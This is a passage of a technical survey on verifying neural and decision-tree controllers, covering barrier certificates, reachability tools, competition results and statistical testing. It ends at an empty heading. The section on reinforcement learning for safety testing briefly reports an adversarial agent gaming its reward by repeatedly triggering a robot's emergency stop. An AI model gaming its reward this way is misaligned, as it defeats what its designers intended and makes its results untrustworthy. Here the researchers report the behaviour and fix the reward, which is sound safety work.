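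Their method first cuts the state space into small cubes and uses bounds on the network's output to find the cubes that the edge might cross. It then lists the linear pieces in these cubes and keeps the ones that actually meet the edge. Finally, it solves an optimization problem for each remaining piece and each place where pieces meet.

*SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) speeds up the check at the edge of the safe set by changing both training and verification. During training, a penalty makes neighbouring points on the edge more likely to share the same active neurons, which leaves fewer pieces to check. For one spacecraft barrier, this reduced the number from over 6,000 to 627 without shrinking the safe set. During verification, the method starts from one piece on the edge and moves to its neighbours by switching one neuron at a time. It tries simple sufficient conditions before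 the exact ones, which take more computation.

*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler exact condition for systems whose policy is already fixed. On each piece that the edge properly crosses, that piece's gradient must satisfy Nagumo's inequality, including at the kinks. If ten pieces meet at a point, the 2023 method may have to examine 1,023 combinations of them, while the new condition needs at most ten checks.

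| Method | State variables | Hidden layers of the barrier | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | 2 | one of 1,024 neurons | 108 s |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | 3 | two of 64 | 3.3 hours |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | 6 | three of 32 | 3.9 hours |
| SEEV | 6 | four of 8 | 60 s |
| SEEV | 8 | four of 16 | 22 s |
| Ren and colleagues | 3 | two of 96 | 5.5 hours |
| Ren and colleagues | 6 | two of 12 | 8.6 hours |

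These times come from different systems and computers, so they only indicate what is feasible. On the same eight-variable problem, the 2023 method ran for more than three hours without finishing. The networks are small by current standards, but the numbers of variables are fairly high, given that Wang puts the practical limit for computing the largest safe set on a grid at about five variables in *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

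Verification is necessary, since seven of the 24 trained barriers that Ren and colleagues tested were invalid. The 2023 method verified only five of the 24 and was inconclusive on the other 19. Ren and colleagues add that even those five results depend on the optimizer having found the true minimum each time, which is hard to confirm for nonlinear systems.

Other methods bound the gradient instead of enumerating pieces. *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) combines linear bounds on the system's motion with bounds on a ReLU network's gradient. Ren and colleagues object that this treats the slope of a ReLU as a step from 0 to 1, which they consider not rigorous enough to prove invariance.

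Smooth activation functions such as tanh have no kinks but also no linear pieces, so Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, compute linear bounds on the barrier, its gradient and the system's motion. They divide the state space into triangles, or higher-dimensional equivalents, and keep halving any triangle in which the bounds are inconclusive. Verifying a barrier with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons took 145 seconds on a modest graphics card, while the general-purpose solver dReal timed out. Verifying a smaller barrier, with two layers of 64 neurons, took 36 minutes and required three million regions.

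Vertovec and colleagues check the control barrier condition throughout the set, but their method subdivides mostly where h or the condition itself is close to zero. In effect, it finds the difficult parts of the edge automatically. In *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aim to reduce the number of subdivisions further with tighter gradient bounds for functions like tanh.

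### Propagating only the edge of an input set

A related shortcut uses the edge of a network's input set rather than the edge of the safe set. To show that the outputs stay within a safe range, *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (2022) checks only the inputs on that edge. In an example from the follow-up, *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (2023), the input set is a square, and dividing its edge into 400 equal pieces was enough. An equally fine grid over the whole square would have 10,000 cells.

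Checking only the edge requires the network to be a *homeomorphism* on the input set, meaning that it is continuous, never gives two inputs the same output, and has a continuous inverse. The edge of the input set then maps onto the edge of the output set. If the edge of the output set lies inside a safe box, so does everything it encloses.

If a network is not invertible, checking only the edge of the input set can miss a forbidden output. For example, a network with one input and two neurons can compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. Over the inputs from −1 to 1, both endpoints give 1, but the input 0 gives 0, which may be forbidden. For networks like this, both papers look for parts of the input set on which the network is invertible, remove them, and analyse what is left.

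A homeomorphism must also have as many outputs as inputs, which rules out most controllers. The car's policy takes two numbers and outputs one, so many states must share an output. The method suits networks that predict a system's next state from its current one, because both states have the same number of variables.

### Filters, shields and backup controllers

A verified barrier can protect a policy that nobody has verified. At each decision, a *safety filter* compares the policy's proposed action with the barrier condition. If the action satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it alone, and otherwise replaces it with the closest action that does. Ames and colleagues write this as an optimization problem, in which k(x) is the proposed action:

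minimize ½‖u − k(x)‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

Computers solve such problems quickly, and if the action has no limits, an explicit formula gives the answer. At 20 m/s and 50 m, the filter would replace a proposal to coast with braking at 2.5 m/s², but wouldn't change a proposal to brake at 4 m/s².

If there are only a few actions to choose from, the filter is often called a *shield*. For the two-action car, the shield brakes if d − 0.1v < v²/10 and otherwise applies the network's action. Full braking is the *backup controller*, which must be able to keep the car in the set from every state where it takes over. With this shield, the small network's car would coast at 14 m/s until the gap was about 20 m and then stop in time. The shield would also correct the earlier policy that coasts only between 40.30 and 40.31 m. Neither correction requires a proof about the network, so engineers can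 retrain or replace the network without repeating the verification.

Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a barrier for a drone that has to avoid a tree trunk, then used dReal to check it together with the drone's ordinary controller. The check failed because in one state near the edge the controller made h fall at a rate of 1.30, whereas not steering at all would have made h rise slightly. The barrier was valid and the failure came only from the controller, so a filter could override the controller in that state and keep its behaviour elsewhere.

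*Control of Flight* (2026) also applies the idea to aircraft. Its design, based on Nagumo's theorem, uses barrier functions to enforce limits on the control inputs and outputs of flight-critical systems. In reinforcement learning, Wang trained a neural barrier for a simulated robot navigating in two dimensions and used it to derive a safe controller.

Marzari and colleagues caution that such certificates only shift the work of verification. When the barrier is a neural network, someone has to verify that network too, and the size limits described above apply to it. They also note that shields have so far worked mainly in small problems with discrete states.

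A barrier that covers too small a set makes the filter intervene earlier than necessary. With h = d − v²/8, the car's shield would start braking at 50 to 52 m instead of 40 to 42 m. A filter also prevents only the failures written into h, so it would let a car stand still forever. It needs a reliable estimate of distance and speed, even when the policy itself works from camera images.

The guarantee also depends on the model. On the wet road from the first section, where the brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s², the shield designed for 5 m/s² would intervene 40 to 42 m from the obstacle, and the car would hit it at 8 to 9 m/s. Designing the shield for the wet road would prevent this, but on a dry road the car would start braking about 10 m earlier than it needs to.

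## How is a controller verified together with the system it controls?

With an invariant set, engineers don't have to follow the system over time, but for many systems nobody has found one. In *reachability analysis*, engineers compute which states the closed loop could reach over time from a whole set of starting states, and check whether any of those reachable states is unsafe.

### Following a set of states

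The analysis repeats four steps for every control period:

1. Take a set that contains every state the system could be in when the policy makes its decision.
2. Compute a set that contains every action the policy could choose there.
3. Compute a set that contains every state the system could pass through before the next decision, and check whether it includes an unsafe one.
4. Keep the states the system could be in at the end of the period and return to step 1.

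If the sets of reachable states contain no unsafe state for, say, 50 periods, the system is safe for that long from every starting state. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) notes that the exact sets are generally intractable to compute for nonlinear systems with neural controllers, so tools compute over-approximations. A proof of safety is still sound, but an over-approximation may include unsafe states that the system can't reach.

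Take the braking car with the rule "brake if the gap is under 50 m, otherwise coast", and suppose it starts at 19 to 20 m/s with a gap of 51 to 52 m:

| Decision | Speed | Gap | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 19 to 20 m/s | 51 to 52 m | Coast |
| Second, nearer part | 19 to 20 m/s | 49 to 50 m | Brake |
| Second, farther part | 19 to 20 m/s | 50 to 50.1 m | Coast |
| Third, from the nearer part | 18.5 to 19.5 m/s | 47.0 to 48.1 m | Brake |
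| Third, from the farther part | 19 to 20 m/s | 48 to 48.2 m | Brake |

From the third decision on, every car brakes until it stops, and following the two boxes to the end shows that none gets closer to the obstacle than 8 m. The second row of boxes already contains a state that no car can reach. A car at 20 m/s with a gap of 50.1 m would have had to start from 52.1 m. This doesn't affect the result here, because a car that starts at 20 m/s and 52 m does end up 8 m away.

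The analysis can also work backwards from the unsafe states to find the starting states that lead to them, as *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes. This resembles the earlier calculation of bad states, except that the car now follows a fixed policy instead of the best possible one.

### How small errors grow

Over many periods, the extra states can far outnumber the real ones. For a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring, position and velocity trace a circle in suitable units, so a square of starting states rotates and returns to its starting position after one full swing. If a tool encloses the rotating square in an upright box eight times per swing, each box is √2 times as wide as the one before, and after one swing the box is 16 times as wide as the true set. This is called the *wrapping effect*. More frequent decisions make it worse. With 100 boxes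 per swing, the final box is about 370 times too wide.

Splitting the starting set makes the computed region smaller. If the tool divides the square into 100 small squares, ten along each side, and uses eight boxes per swing, each small square still grows to 16 times its width, but together they cover a region only 2.5 times as wide as the original square. This takes 100 analyses instead of one. The same division would take 10,000 analyses for a system with four uncertain starting values and a million for one with six.

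Another remedy is to use a better shape. A *zonotope* is a symmetric, flat-sided shape that can be tilted and stretched, so it can rotate with the weight without adding any error. A *Taylor model* describes a curved set by a polynomial plus a small interval that bounds the polynomial's error.

Analyzing a neural controller introduces a further error if the tool doesn't track which action goes with which state. Suppose a network reads a number x and outputs −x/2, and the system adds this output to x. The true value of x then halves in every period. But if the tool stores only separate ranges, −1 to 1 for x and −½ to ½ for the action, it computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next x. After ten periods its range reaches 57.7 in each direction, while the true value is within 0.001 of zero.

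To avoid this, tools describe the network's output as a function of the state. The method in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between bounding the network with CROWN and calculating the motion until the next decision, using Taylor models for both. Tools can also analyse several periods as a single problem, which *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls *symbolic* analysis. Its term for starting from a new box after each period is *concrete* analysis, which may become too coarse.

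In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) treat the entire run as one large network, with a copy of the controller and the system for each time step, and apply branch-and-bound to it. Their method can split the range of a state at any time step as well as the neurons of any copy. They report significant improvements over earlier tools but still describe scalability as the central obstacle, because existing tools can't handle the networks and dynamics that real autonomous systems use.

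*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) compares two methods on a rover with three state variables, working backwards from an obstacle. Results from the set-based tool NNV were 1.9 to 3.2 times more conservative than those from a grid-based method, and the ratio grew as errors accumulated. But the grid already had a million cells, and its size grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the grid-based method only works for small systems.

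### Splitting a set at a tree's tests

In 2023, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues presented the first algorithm that directly verifies a decision tree controlling a continuous-time system (*Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*). The algorithm keeps a list of sets of states still to be explored, each with the time at which the system could be there. It passes each set down the tree. At a test such as "x ≤ 3", the whole set follows one branch if all its states give the same result. Otherwise the algorithm splits the set at x = 3 and sends each part down its own branch. When a set reaches a leaf, its action is known exactly, and the algorithm uses a Taylor model to compute the motion until the next decision.

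The cuts cause most of the error. A Taylor model can approximate a curved set closely, but half of a curved set is hard to describe, so the algorithm replaces each half with a box. It can skip the cut if all the leaves that the set reaches have the same action.

The algorithm checks the whole period between decisions as well as its end. Suppose a drone is rising at 1 m/s when the controller orders a downward acceleration of 10 m/s² for 0.2 s. The drone ends at its original height, but halfway through it is 5 cm higher. If the ceiling is 3 cm above the starting height, the drone breaks the limit, and a check only at decision times would miss this. Proofs that treat time as separate steps have this gap unless someone also shows that the system stays within its limits between steps.

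Schilling and colleagues tested the algorithm on trees that imitate neural networks:

| System | Nodes in the tree | What they proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor drone | 177 | It stays in a corridor and reaches the end | 84 s |
| Cart with a pole on top | 5 | The pole stays nearly upright | 15 s |
| Acrobot, a two-link pendulum | 7 or 9 | The free end swings up to a target height | 101 or 113 s |
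| Car in a valley | 9 | It reaches the hilltop within 132 steps | 7 s |

The reported times are longer for some of these systems, including 6.5 minutes for the quadrotor. Earlier researchers had verified the neural network that the quadrotor's tree imitates, but they had to divide the starting set into 16 parts, each of which took between 10 and 59 minutes, while the tree needed no division. However, the two analyses used different tools, and the proof for the tree doesn't apply to the network, which is a different controller.

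A tree's size is a poor guide to how long the analysis takes. In principle, every set can split at every decision. The cart's tree has three leaves, so 25 decisions could produce 3²⁵ sets, or about 850 billion. In practice, a set usually falls entirely on one side of each test and doesn't split. Schilling and colleagues found that analysis time depends most on how many times a set straddles a threshold. They also gave the same problems to a general-purpose tool that doesn't exploit the tree's structure. On the cart problem, it completed four of the 25 periods in 22 seconds, then got stuck at the first split.

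### Larger trees and longer runs

König and colleagues tried to verify bigger trees for the cart, with seven levels of tests, and required the cart to stay on its track as well as the pole to stay up. Their boxes are typically at most 0.02% too wide at each step. But if a box overlaps a neighbouring leaf even slightly, it produces an extra piece with a different action, and these pieces accumulate. The verifier covered 64 steps on average with the original trees and at least 93 after retraining, then usually ran out of memory. It did not prove any retrained tree safe for all 200 steps, which is four seconds of balancing.

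Dividing the starting set helped here too. König and colleagues took the part of the set that led to the first apparent violation and split it into 16 boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, the analysis of every box got past the step where the original analysis had failed. But some of the trees do have real faults. One tree with a nearly perfect average score dropped the pole or left the track from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A thousand random test runs would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of exposing this fault.

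Results were much better for the car in the valley. Because the car always starts at rest, only its starting position varies, so König and colleagues could divide the range of positions into 16,384 slices. In 53 of 60 runs, they obtained a tree that provably drives the car to the hilltop within 200 steps from every starting position in the standard benchmark. Earlier proofs had covered only 15% to 30% of those positions. Over-approximation was rarely the reason a slice remained unproved. In a separate test with coarser slices, 98.6% of the unproved ones contained an actual failure.

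### Decision trees that imitate computers

Checking a single decision is easy for a decision tree and NP-complete for a ReLU network, but in closed loop this advantage disappears in the worst case. Schilling and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always decide whether a tree-controlled system eventually reaches its goal without first entering an unsafe state. This holds even when the system is so simple that the policy's action is just the amount by which each state variable changes.

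The proof turns such a system into a computer. Two state variables serve as counters, and a third tracks the next instruction in a program. The tree tests the third variable to find the instruction, then chooses an action that carries it out by adding 1 to a counter, subtracting 1, or jumping to another instruction. Two counters are enough to simulate any computer. The system reaches its goal exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts.

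With a time limit, the problem becomes decidable but is PSPACE-complete. A computer can solve it using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but may take unreasonably long. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and most computer scientists believe they are harder. The proof is similar, but the tree now simulates a computer with limited memory, using one state variable for each memory cell.

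Neural networks are subject to the same limits because they can also simulate any computer. For many nonlinear systems, it is undecidable whether the system ever reaches a given region, even without a controller.

Although the problem is undecidable in general, Schilling and colleagues proved that their cart keeps the pole up forever, not just for 25 periods. Whenever their program cut a set at one of the tree's tests, it also checked whether the resulting boxes lay inside sets it had already explored. Once all the remaining sets lay inside explored ones, further analysis could add nothing, so the explored states formed an invariant set like those in the previous section. The containment held only for the pole's angle and its rate of change, which are also the only variables the tree tests. The proof therefore shows that the pole stays within 0.06 radians (about 3.4°) of vertical, but not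 that the cart stays on a track of limited length.

### Sudden changes of action

A tree can give very different actions to two nearly identical states. Under the 50 m rule, a car with a gap of 49.9 m brakes fully and one with a gap of 50.1 m coasts, so a tool has to follow them separately. A network that outputs a braking force usually gives both cars almost the same force, which lets the tool keep them in one set. Schilling and colleagues argue that this smoothness helps set-based analysis, and that tools designed for neural controllers therefore don't work on trees.

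Their argument applies to networks with continuous outputs. But a network that scores a few actions and picks the highest-scoring one switches abruptly between them, as a decision tree does.

Fixed actions also avoid most of the work of bounding a network over a continuous region. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* points this out for its own controllers, which divide the states into boxes with one action each. In the earlier example, where x halves in every period, the error came from not knowing which action goes with which state. This error can't occur inside a tree's leaf, where there is only one action. A tree is easier to follow while the set of states stays within one leaf, but a smooth network may be easier when the set would keep crossing thresholds.

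### The 2026 competition for neural controllers

The best overview of what tools can do with neural controllers is an annual competition on closed-loop systems. In the latest edition, which Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. The organizers emphasize that they don't aim to rank the tools. These are the times, in seconds, that three of the tools took to prove some of the properties:

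| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle robot | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | Undecided | 67 | 825 |
| Quadrotor drone | 33 | 3,466 | Undecided |
| Navigation, standard controller | 412 | 135 | Not verified |
| Navigation, controller trained for robustness | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | Undecided | No result | Undecided |
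| Cart-pole | 227, from a smaller starting set | Undecided | No result |

No tool was best on every system. On the quadrotor, CORA took about half a minute and CROWN-Reach almost an hour, while JuliaReach gave no conclusive result. On the double pendulum, only CORA failed.

Much of the difference comes from how finely a tool has to divide the starting set. CROWN-Reach used 1,024 parts for the quadrotor. For the double pendulum, it used 225, while JuliaReach needed 72. For the navigation task, CROWN-Reach needed 640 parts with the standard controller and 25 with the robust one.

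The tools can also prove that a controller fails. All three found violations in the airplane benchmark and in a second double-pendulum controller. An ordinary simulation isn't enough to prove a violation because it contains numerical errors, so CORA and JuliaReach apply reachability analysis to a single failing run, which gives bounds guaranteed to contain the system's path.

The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously instead of at intervals. The other three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its requirement when it acts every 0.05 s, but immrax found a run in which the same network, reacting continuously, violates it. A proof for one timing therefore may not hold for another.

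Cart-pole was hard for most tools. The controller makes 50 decisions a second, and the cart and pole must be almost exactly centred after eight seconds and stay that way for two more, so the analysis has to follow 500 decisions, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent decisions make the computed sets too large, as in the spring example. CORA succeeded only after reducing each starting range to 40% of its length, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume because there are four state variables.

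The networks in the competition have at most about a thousand neurons, far fewer than the largest networks that tools can check in isolation. Progress has also been slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 competition, which used the same 12 benchmarks. The returning tools settled essentially the same cases in both years. The main change was in speed, with JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum, for example, falling from 40 minutes to 14.

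When a controller works from camera images, a verification tool also has to bound what the camera could show. Limiting the change in each pixel is not much use, because a small change in the camera's angle can alter every pixel. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, instead describe how each object in the image moves. For the acrobot, they rotate and shift the image of each link according to the link's angle. They then bound every pixel by linear functions of those angles and pass the bounds through the network and the system's dynamics. Unlike methods that rely on a learned image generator, this gives a guarantee for every image their drawing rules can produce. They tested it on simple simulated tasks such as the cart-pole, whose images consist of a few moving parts.

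### Training networks that are easier to verify

The two navigation controllers in the competition differ in how they were trained, and CORA verified the robust one about 180 times faster. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) explains how the robust one was trained. Ordinary training feeds the network one state at a time, while this method feeds it a small set of states containing everything the sensors might report. It then computes a set that encloses all the resulting actions. The training objective rewards good actions but also penalizes the width of this set. The network learns to respond similarly to similar states, which keeps the sets small when a verifier later follows them through the loop.

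Wendl and colleagues ran four tools on their navigation controllers:

| Tool | Standard training | Training with sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 s | 2.0 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 s | 21 s |
| JuliaReach | Not verified | 4.5 s |
| NNV | Not verified | 1,903 s |

Training used the same set representation as CORA, so CORA's large gain might have been a special case. The other tools represent sets differently and their results also improved, which suggests that the controller itself is easier to verify.

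Across the benchmarks, controllers trained with sets could tolerate sensor errors up to nine times as large before verification failed. A more common approach, training on the worst individual errors an attacker could find, made controllers more robust to the kind of attack used in training but didn't improve the worst case that verification could guarantee.

The simpler version of the method less than doubled the training time. A more significant drawback is that the controllers become more cautious. One drone reached its target height more slowly, and such controllers can perform worse than ordinary ones when there is little or no sensor error. For a braking car, smooth control would probably mean braking earlier, because a controller whose braking force can change only gradually with the gap can't go from coasting to full braking within the 2 m boundary band at 20 m/s.

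Set-based training doesn't guarantee that a controller is safe, so it still has to be verified. For complex simulated robots, such as a hopping leg, Wendl and colleagues could only test the controller's robustness by attacking it, because no existing tool could verify the controller and robot together.

### What the starting sets leave out

A closed-loop proof covers only the states that the system can reach from a given starting set, and starting sets are often very small. The navigation robot starts within a square 0.2 units wide, with its speed and direction fixed. In a benchmark on controlling a rigid body's orientation, each of the six starting ranges is 0.01 wide. Schilling and colleagues' acrobot starts either in a single position or with each link's angle within a range of 0.001 radians, about 0.06°. JuliaReach couldn't verify the competition's quadrotor for the original starting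 set, but it proved the property when all six starting ranges were cut to 1% of their width, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

Even a large starting set may not include any boundary states. In the cruise-control benchmark, the car ahead starts anywhere within a 20 m range, but the starting gap is at least 26 m longer than the required safe distance. If the controller works well, the car never reaches a state where a single wrong action could cause a collision, so the proof may not show what the controller would do there.

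The 50 m rule at the start of this section is a simple example. Cars that start with gaps of 51 to 52 m brake early enough to keep a margin of 8 m and never enter the boundary band. The proof would still hold if the rule made cars coast everywhere in that band. But if another vehicle pulled in ahead and left a gap of 41 m at 20 m/s, the changed rule would cause a crash that the original rule would avoid.

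To verify a controller at boundary states, engineers have to include those states in the starting set. For example, they could take a boundary state found in a simulator and track where the system can go from a small box of states around it. The box must not include any unrecoverable states. The competition doesn't separate these from recoverable ones, so the violations found in the airplane benchmark show that its controller fails, but not whether a better one could have succeeded from the same states.

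Over-approximation is also most harmful at boundary states. A car that brakes fully from 20 m/s when it is 40 m from an obstacle stops exactly at the obstacle, so any error in the computed gap makes the result inconclusive.

The docking benchmark comes close to this situation. The spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that falls as it approaches its target. At the worst corner of the starting set, its speed is 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s. The controller makes a decision every second, and in that time a thrust of only 0.1 newtons in the direction of travel would push the 12 kg craft over the limit. Simulations suggest that the controller is safe, but the set of reachable states CORA computed grew too large to prove it. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved shape of the speed limit, though the narrow margin probably contributes. JuliaReach could prove the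 property only after the range of starting speeds was halved, which removed the states closest to the limit.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* reports that its repair method, described earlier, succeeded on a docking task with a different kind of controller. This suggests that the kind of controller can matter as much as the tool.

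## What can sampled scenarios show about a neural controller?

Many neural controllers are too large for closed-loop verification, and engineers often have a simulator of the system but no equations that a verifier could use. They can still run the controller in many scenarios and count the failures. A scenario fixes everything that varies between runs, such as the starting state, the road and the weather.

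### What a run of passes proves

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of all scenarios. A scenario drawn at random passes with probability 1 − p, so N independent scenarios all pass with probability

(1 − p)^N

Let p be the probability that the controller fails an independently sampled scenario. If p is 1 in 1,000, the probability of 3,000 passes in a row is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%, and it is lower still for any higher p. An engineer who sees 3,000 passes can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000. For small p, the number of passes needed for 95% confidence is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

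| Failure rate to rule out | Passes for 95% confidence | Passes for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

Raising the confidence level takes relatively few more tests, but every tenfold reduction in the failure rate to be ruled out takes ten times as many. At ten seconds a run, 3 million runs would take one computer 347 days, although a thousand computers could finish overnight. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 4,700 tests instead of 3,000 to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

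The calculation assumes that the scenarios are independent draws from the conditions in which the controller will work. Three thousand tests on the same 30 roads show little about other roads. The thousand decisions in a single run count as one test, because each depends on the ones before it. If real roads are sometimes icy and the simulated ones never are, the bound doesn't cover ice. The controller must also stay the same. Retraining it after a failure produces a new controller, and the count has to start again.

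Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, build this kind of test into the training of neural controllers for a cart with a pole and for a quadrotor. They accept a controller only if they have 99% confidence that it breaks a safety limit, or performs worse than promised, in at most 1% of scenarios. By the formula above, that takes 459 passes in a row. They draw the starting states evenly from an ellipsoid in the state space. If the controller fails a scenario, they add that scenario to the training set, retrain, and restart the check. After accepting a controller, they enlarge the ellipsoid along one axis and repeat the process.

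The final regions had 6.14 times the volume of a mathematically certified one for the cart and 224 times the volume for the quadrotor. The difference between these ratios can be explained by the number of state variables, which is four for the cart and 12 for the quadrotor. Stretching a region by 57% along every axis multiplies its volume by about 6 in four dimensions and by about 224 in 12.

Average reward was again a poor guide to safety. Four quadrotor controllers trained by more common methods ended training with similar rewards, but they broke the safety limits in 5% to 48% of scenarios in the original region.

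Even if the count restarts after each change, repeated rounds of testing make it more likely that a faulty controller will pass. A controller that fails in exactly 1% of scenarios has a 1% chance of passing all 459 tests. If engineers test 20 such controllers in succession, there is an 18% chance that at least one passes. Engineers who expect many rounds can compensate by requiring higher confidence in each.

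The bound also holds only for the simulator that produced the tests. The controllers from the first round of Curcio and colleagues' training passed the check on the original region. But one failed to stabilise the pole when the researchers deployed it, and neither of the two quadrotor versions completed its course in a more detailed simulator. The final versions flew a real quadrotor, even in the wind from a large fan.

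### Rare scenarios and boundary states

A low failure rate doesn't show that a controller is safe in any particular state. The car that brakes everywhere in the boundary band except at gaps between 40.30 and 40.31 m crashes in one approach out of 200 at 20 m/s. If only one simulated drive in 1,000 includes an approach at that speed, the failure rate is 1 in 200,000, and the car has a 98.5% chance of passing 3,000 tests. After those passes, the engineer would correctly conclude that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 drives, even though it crashes whenever it makes a decision at 20 m/s and a gap of 40.305 m.

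Finding this fault with 95% probability takes about 600,000 random drives, but only 598 tests if each one starts in the boundary band at 20 m/s. Test suites built from boundary states, such as those for Super Mario, have this advantage. However, the failure rate they measure differs from the rate in use. In the example, the car fails 1,000 times as often in the tests as on the road.

*Importance sampling* corrects for this. The engineer draws scenarios from a distribution q that favours dangerous ones, then gives each failure a smaller weight if the scenario is rarer in real use than in the tests:

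estimated p = (1/N) × sum of f(x)/q(x) over the failed tests

Here f(x) is the probability of scenario x in use and q(x) is its probability in the tests. For the car, every weight is 1/1,000, so a failure rate of 1 in 200 in the band becomes 1 in 200,000 overall. Estimating the rate with a typical error of 10% takes about 20,000 tests in the band, compared with 20 million ordinary drives.

The method works only if the tests include every kind of scenario in which the controller can fail. If the car also crashes at 30 m/s and q never produces that speed, the estimate is too low, and the engineer cannot tell from the results. The engineer also has to know how common each scenario is in real use, which is often least certain for rare scenarios.

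### Searching for failures

An engineer who only wants to find failures can ignore the controller's weights and use each test result to choose the next test. One such method, *fuzzing*, starts with a pool of scenarios, makes small random changes to them, and keeps the variants that look promising. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) compares two fuzzers. One of them, MDPFuzz, favours scenarios in which the controller earned little reward or went through unfamiliar states.

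*Falsification* typically replaces the reward with a score that measures how close a run came to breaking a formal requirement. For the car, the requirement might be that the gap never falls below zero, and the score is then the smallest gap during the run. A run that ends 1 m from the obstacle passes, but it is closer to failing than one that ends 8 m away. The search therefore tries scenarios similar to the first run's next, and it can find a crash this way even if every earlier run passed.

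This helps only if runs get gradually worse on the way to a failure. At 20 m/s, a car that starts braking at 41 m stops with 1 m to spare, and one that starts at 40 m stops with none. The score therefore draws the search towards 40 m. The search would find the fault at 40.30 m only if it happened to land in that single centimetre on the way.

Researchers can also train a second learning program to cause failures. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) gave such a program control of a simulated factory worker and rewarded it for risky encounters with a delivery robot. The robot's controller was not a neural network, but the method would work the same way on one. At first the program collected a reward at every moment of a run, so it learned to step in front of the robot, trigger an emergency stop, step back so that the robot restarted, and repeat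 this until time ran out. This behaviour disappeared when they rewarded only the riskiest moment of each run.

The revised program caused more collisions than a randomly moving worker in 24 of 27 comparisons, but the collisions were not much more varied. The program found more types of collision than random movement did in four of the nine combinations of starting positions and scanner settings, and fewer in one.

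### Predicting failures before running them

A single run in a detailed simulator can take tens of seconds. To save time, researchers train a *surrogate model* to predict which scenarios will fail, then run only the scenarios most likely to fail. Earlier surrogates for learned controllers mostly predicted pass or fail directly from a scenario's settings. The surrogate in *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) predicts how the whole run would unfold.

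DreamTest learns from the controller's training log, which contains the observations, actions and outcomes of every run. Given a new scenario, it predicts the controller's first action, the state that follows, the next action, and so on. At each step it also predicts the probability that the run ends there and the probability that ending there is a failure. It multiplies these two probabilities, adds up the products over the run, and averages the totals of several predicted runs. The simulator then checks the scenarios that the search proposes.

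Xu and colleagues allowed each method 50 simulator runs and counted only failures that were not already in the training log. The table gives the average for the best version of each approach:

| Task | DreamTest | Best other surrogate | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 14.5 | 11.2 | 0.5 |
| Keeping a humanoid robot upright | 21.5 | 17.6 | At most 4 |
| Driving from camera images (DonkeyCar) | 12.2 | 6.8 | Fewer than 1 |

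The advantage over the best other surrogate was statistically significant for parking and driving, but not for the humanoid. DreamTest in this form combines ten models, each of which takes 20 minutes to an hour to train. Ranking 3,000 scenarios then takes about half a minute.

Imagining the run matters most when the outcome depends on a long interaction. When the researchers used the same trained model to predict failures without imagining the run, its accuracy at ranking DonkeyCar failures fell by more than half. Its accuracy for the humanoid barely changed, probably because the robot's starting pose largely determines whether it falls.

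A test result also applies only to the version of the controller that was tested. When Xu and colleagues reran about 4,500 parking scenarios from the training log with the final controller, 71 of the roughly 120 recorded failures became passes, and 20 passes became failures. Failure counts can also mislead, because a search may repeat failures already in the log. In one DonkeyCar experiment, a genetic search guided by DreamTest found about 37 failures in 50 tests, but 33 of them were exact copies of logged failures.

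The imagined runs are approximate, and an imagined car sometimes keeps driving after the real one would have crashed. These errors can waste tests or miss failures, but they can't produce a false report of a failure, because the simulator confirms each one. Still, 50 passes would be weak evidence of safety, since the model may be wrong about exactly the scenarios that fail.

### Priority random testing

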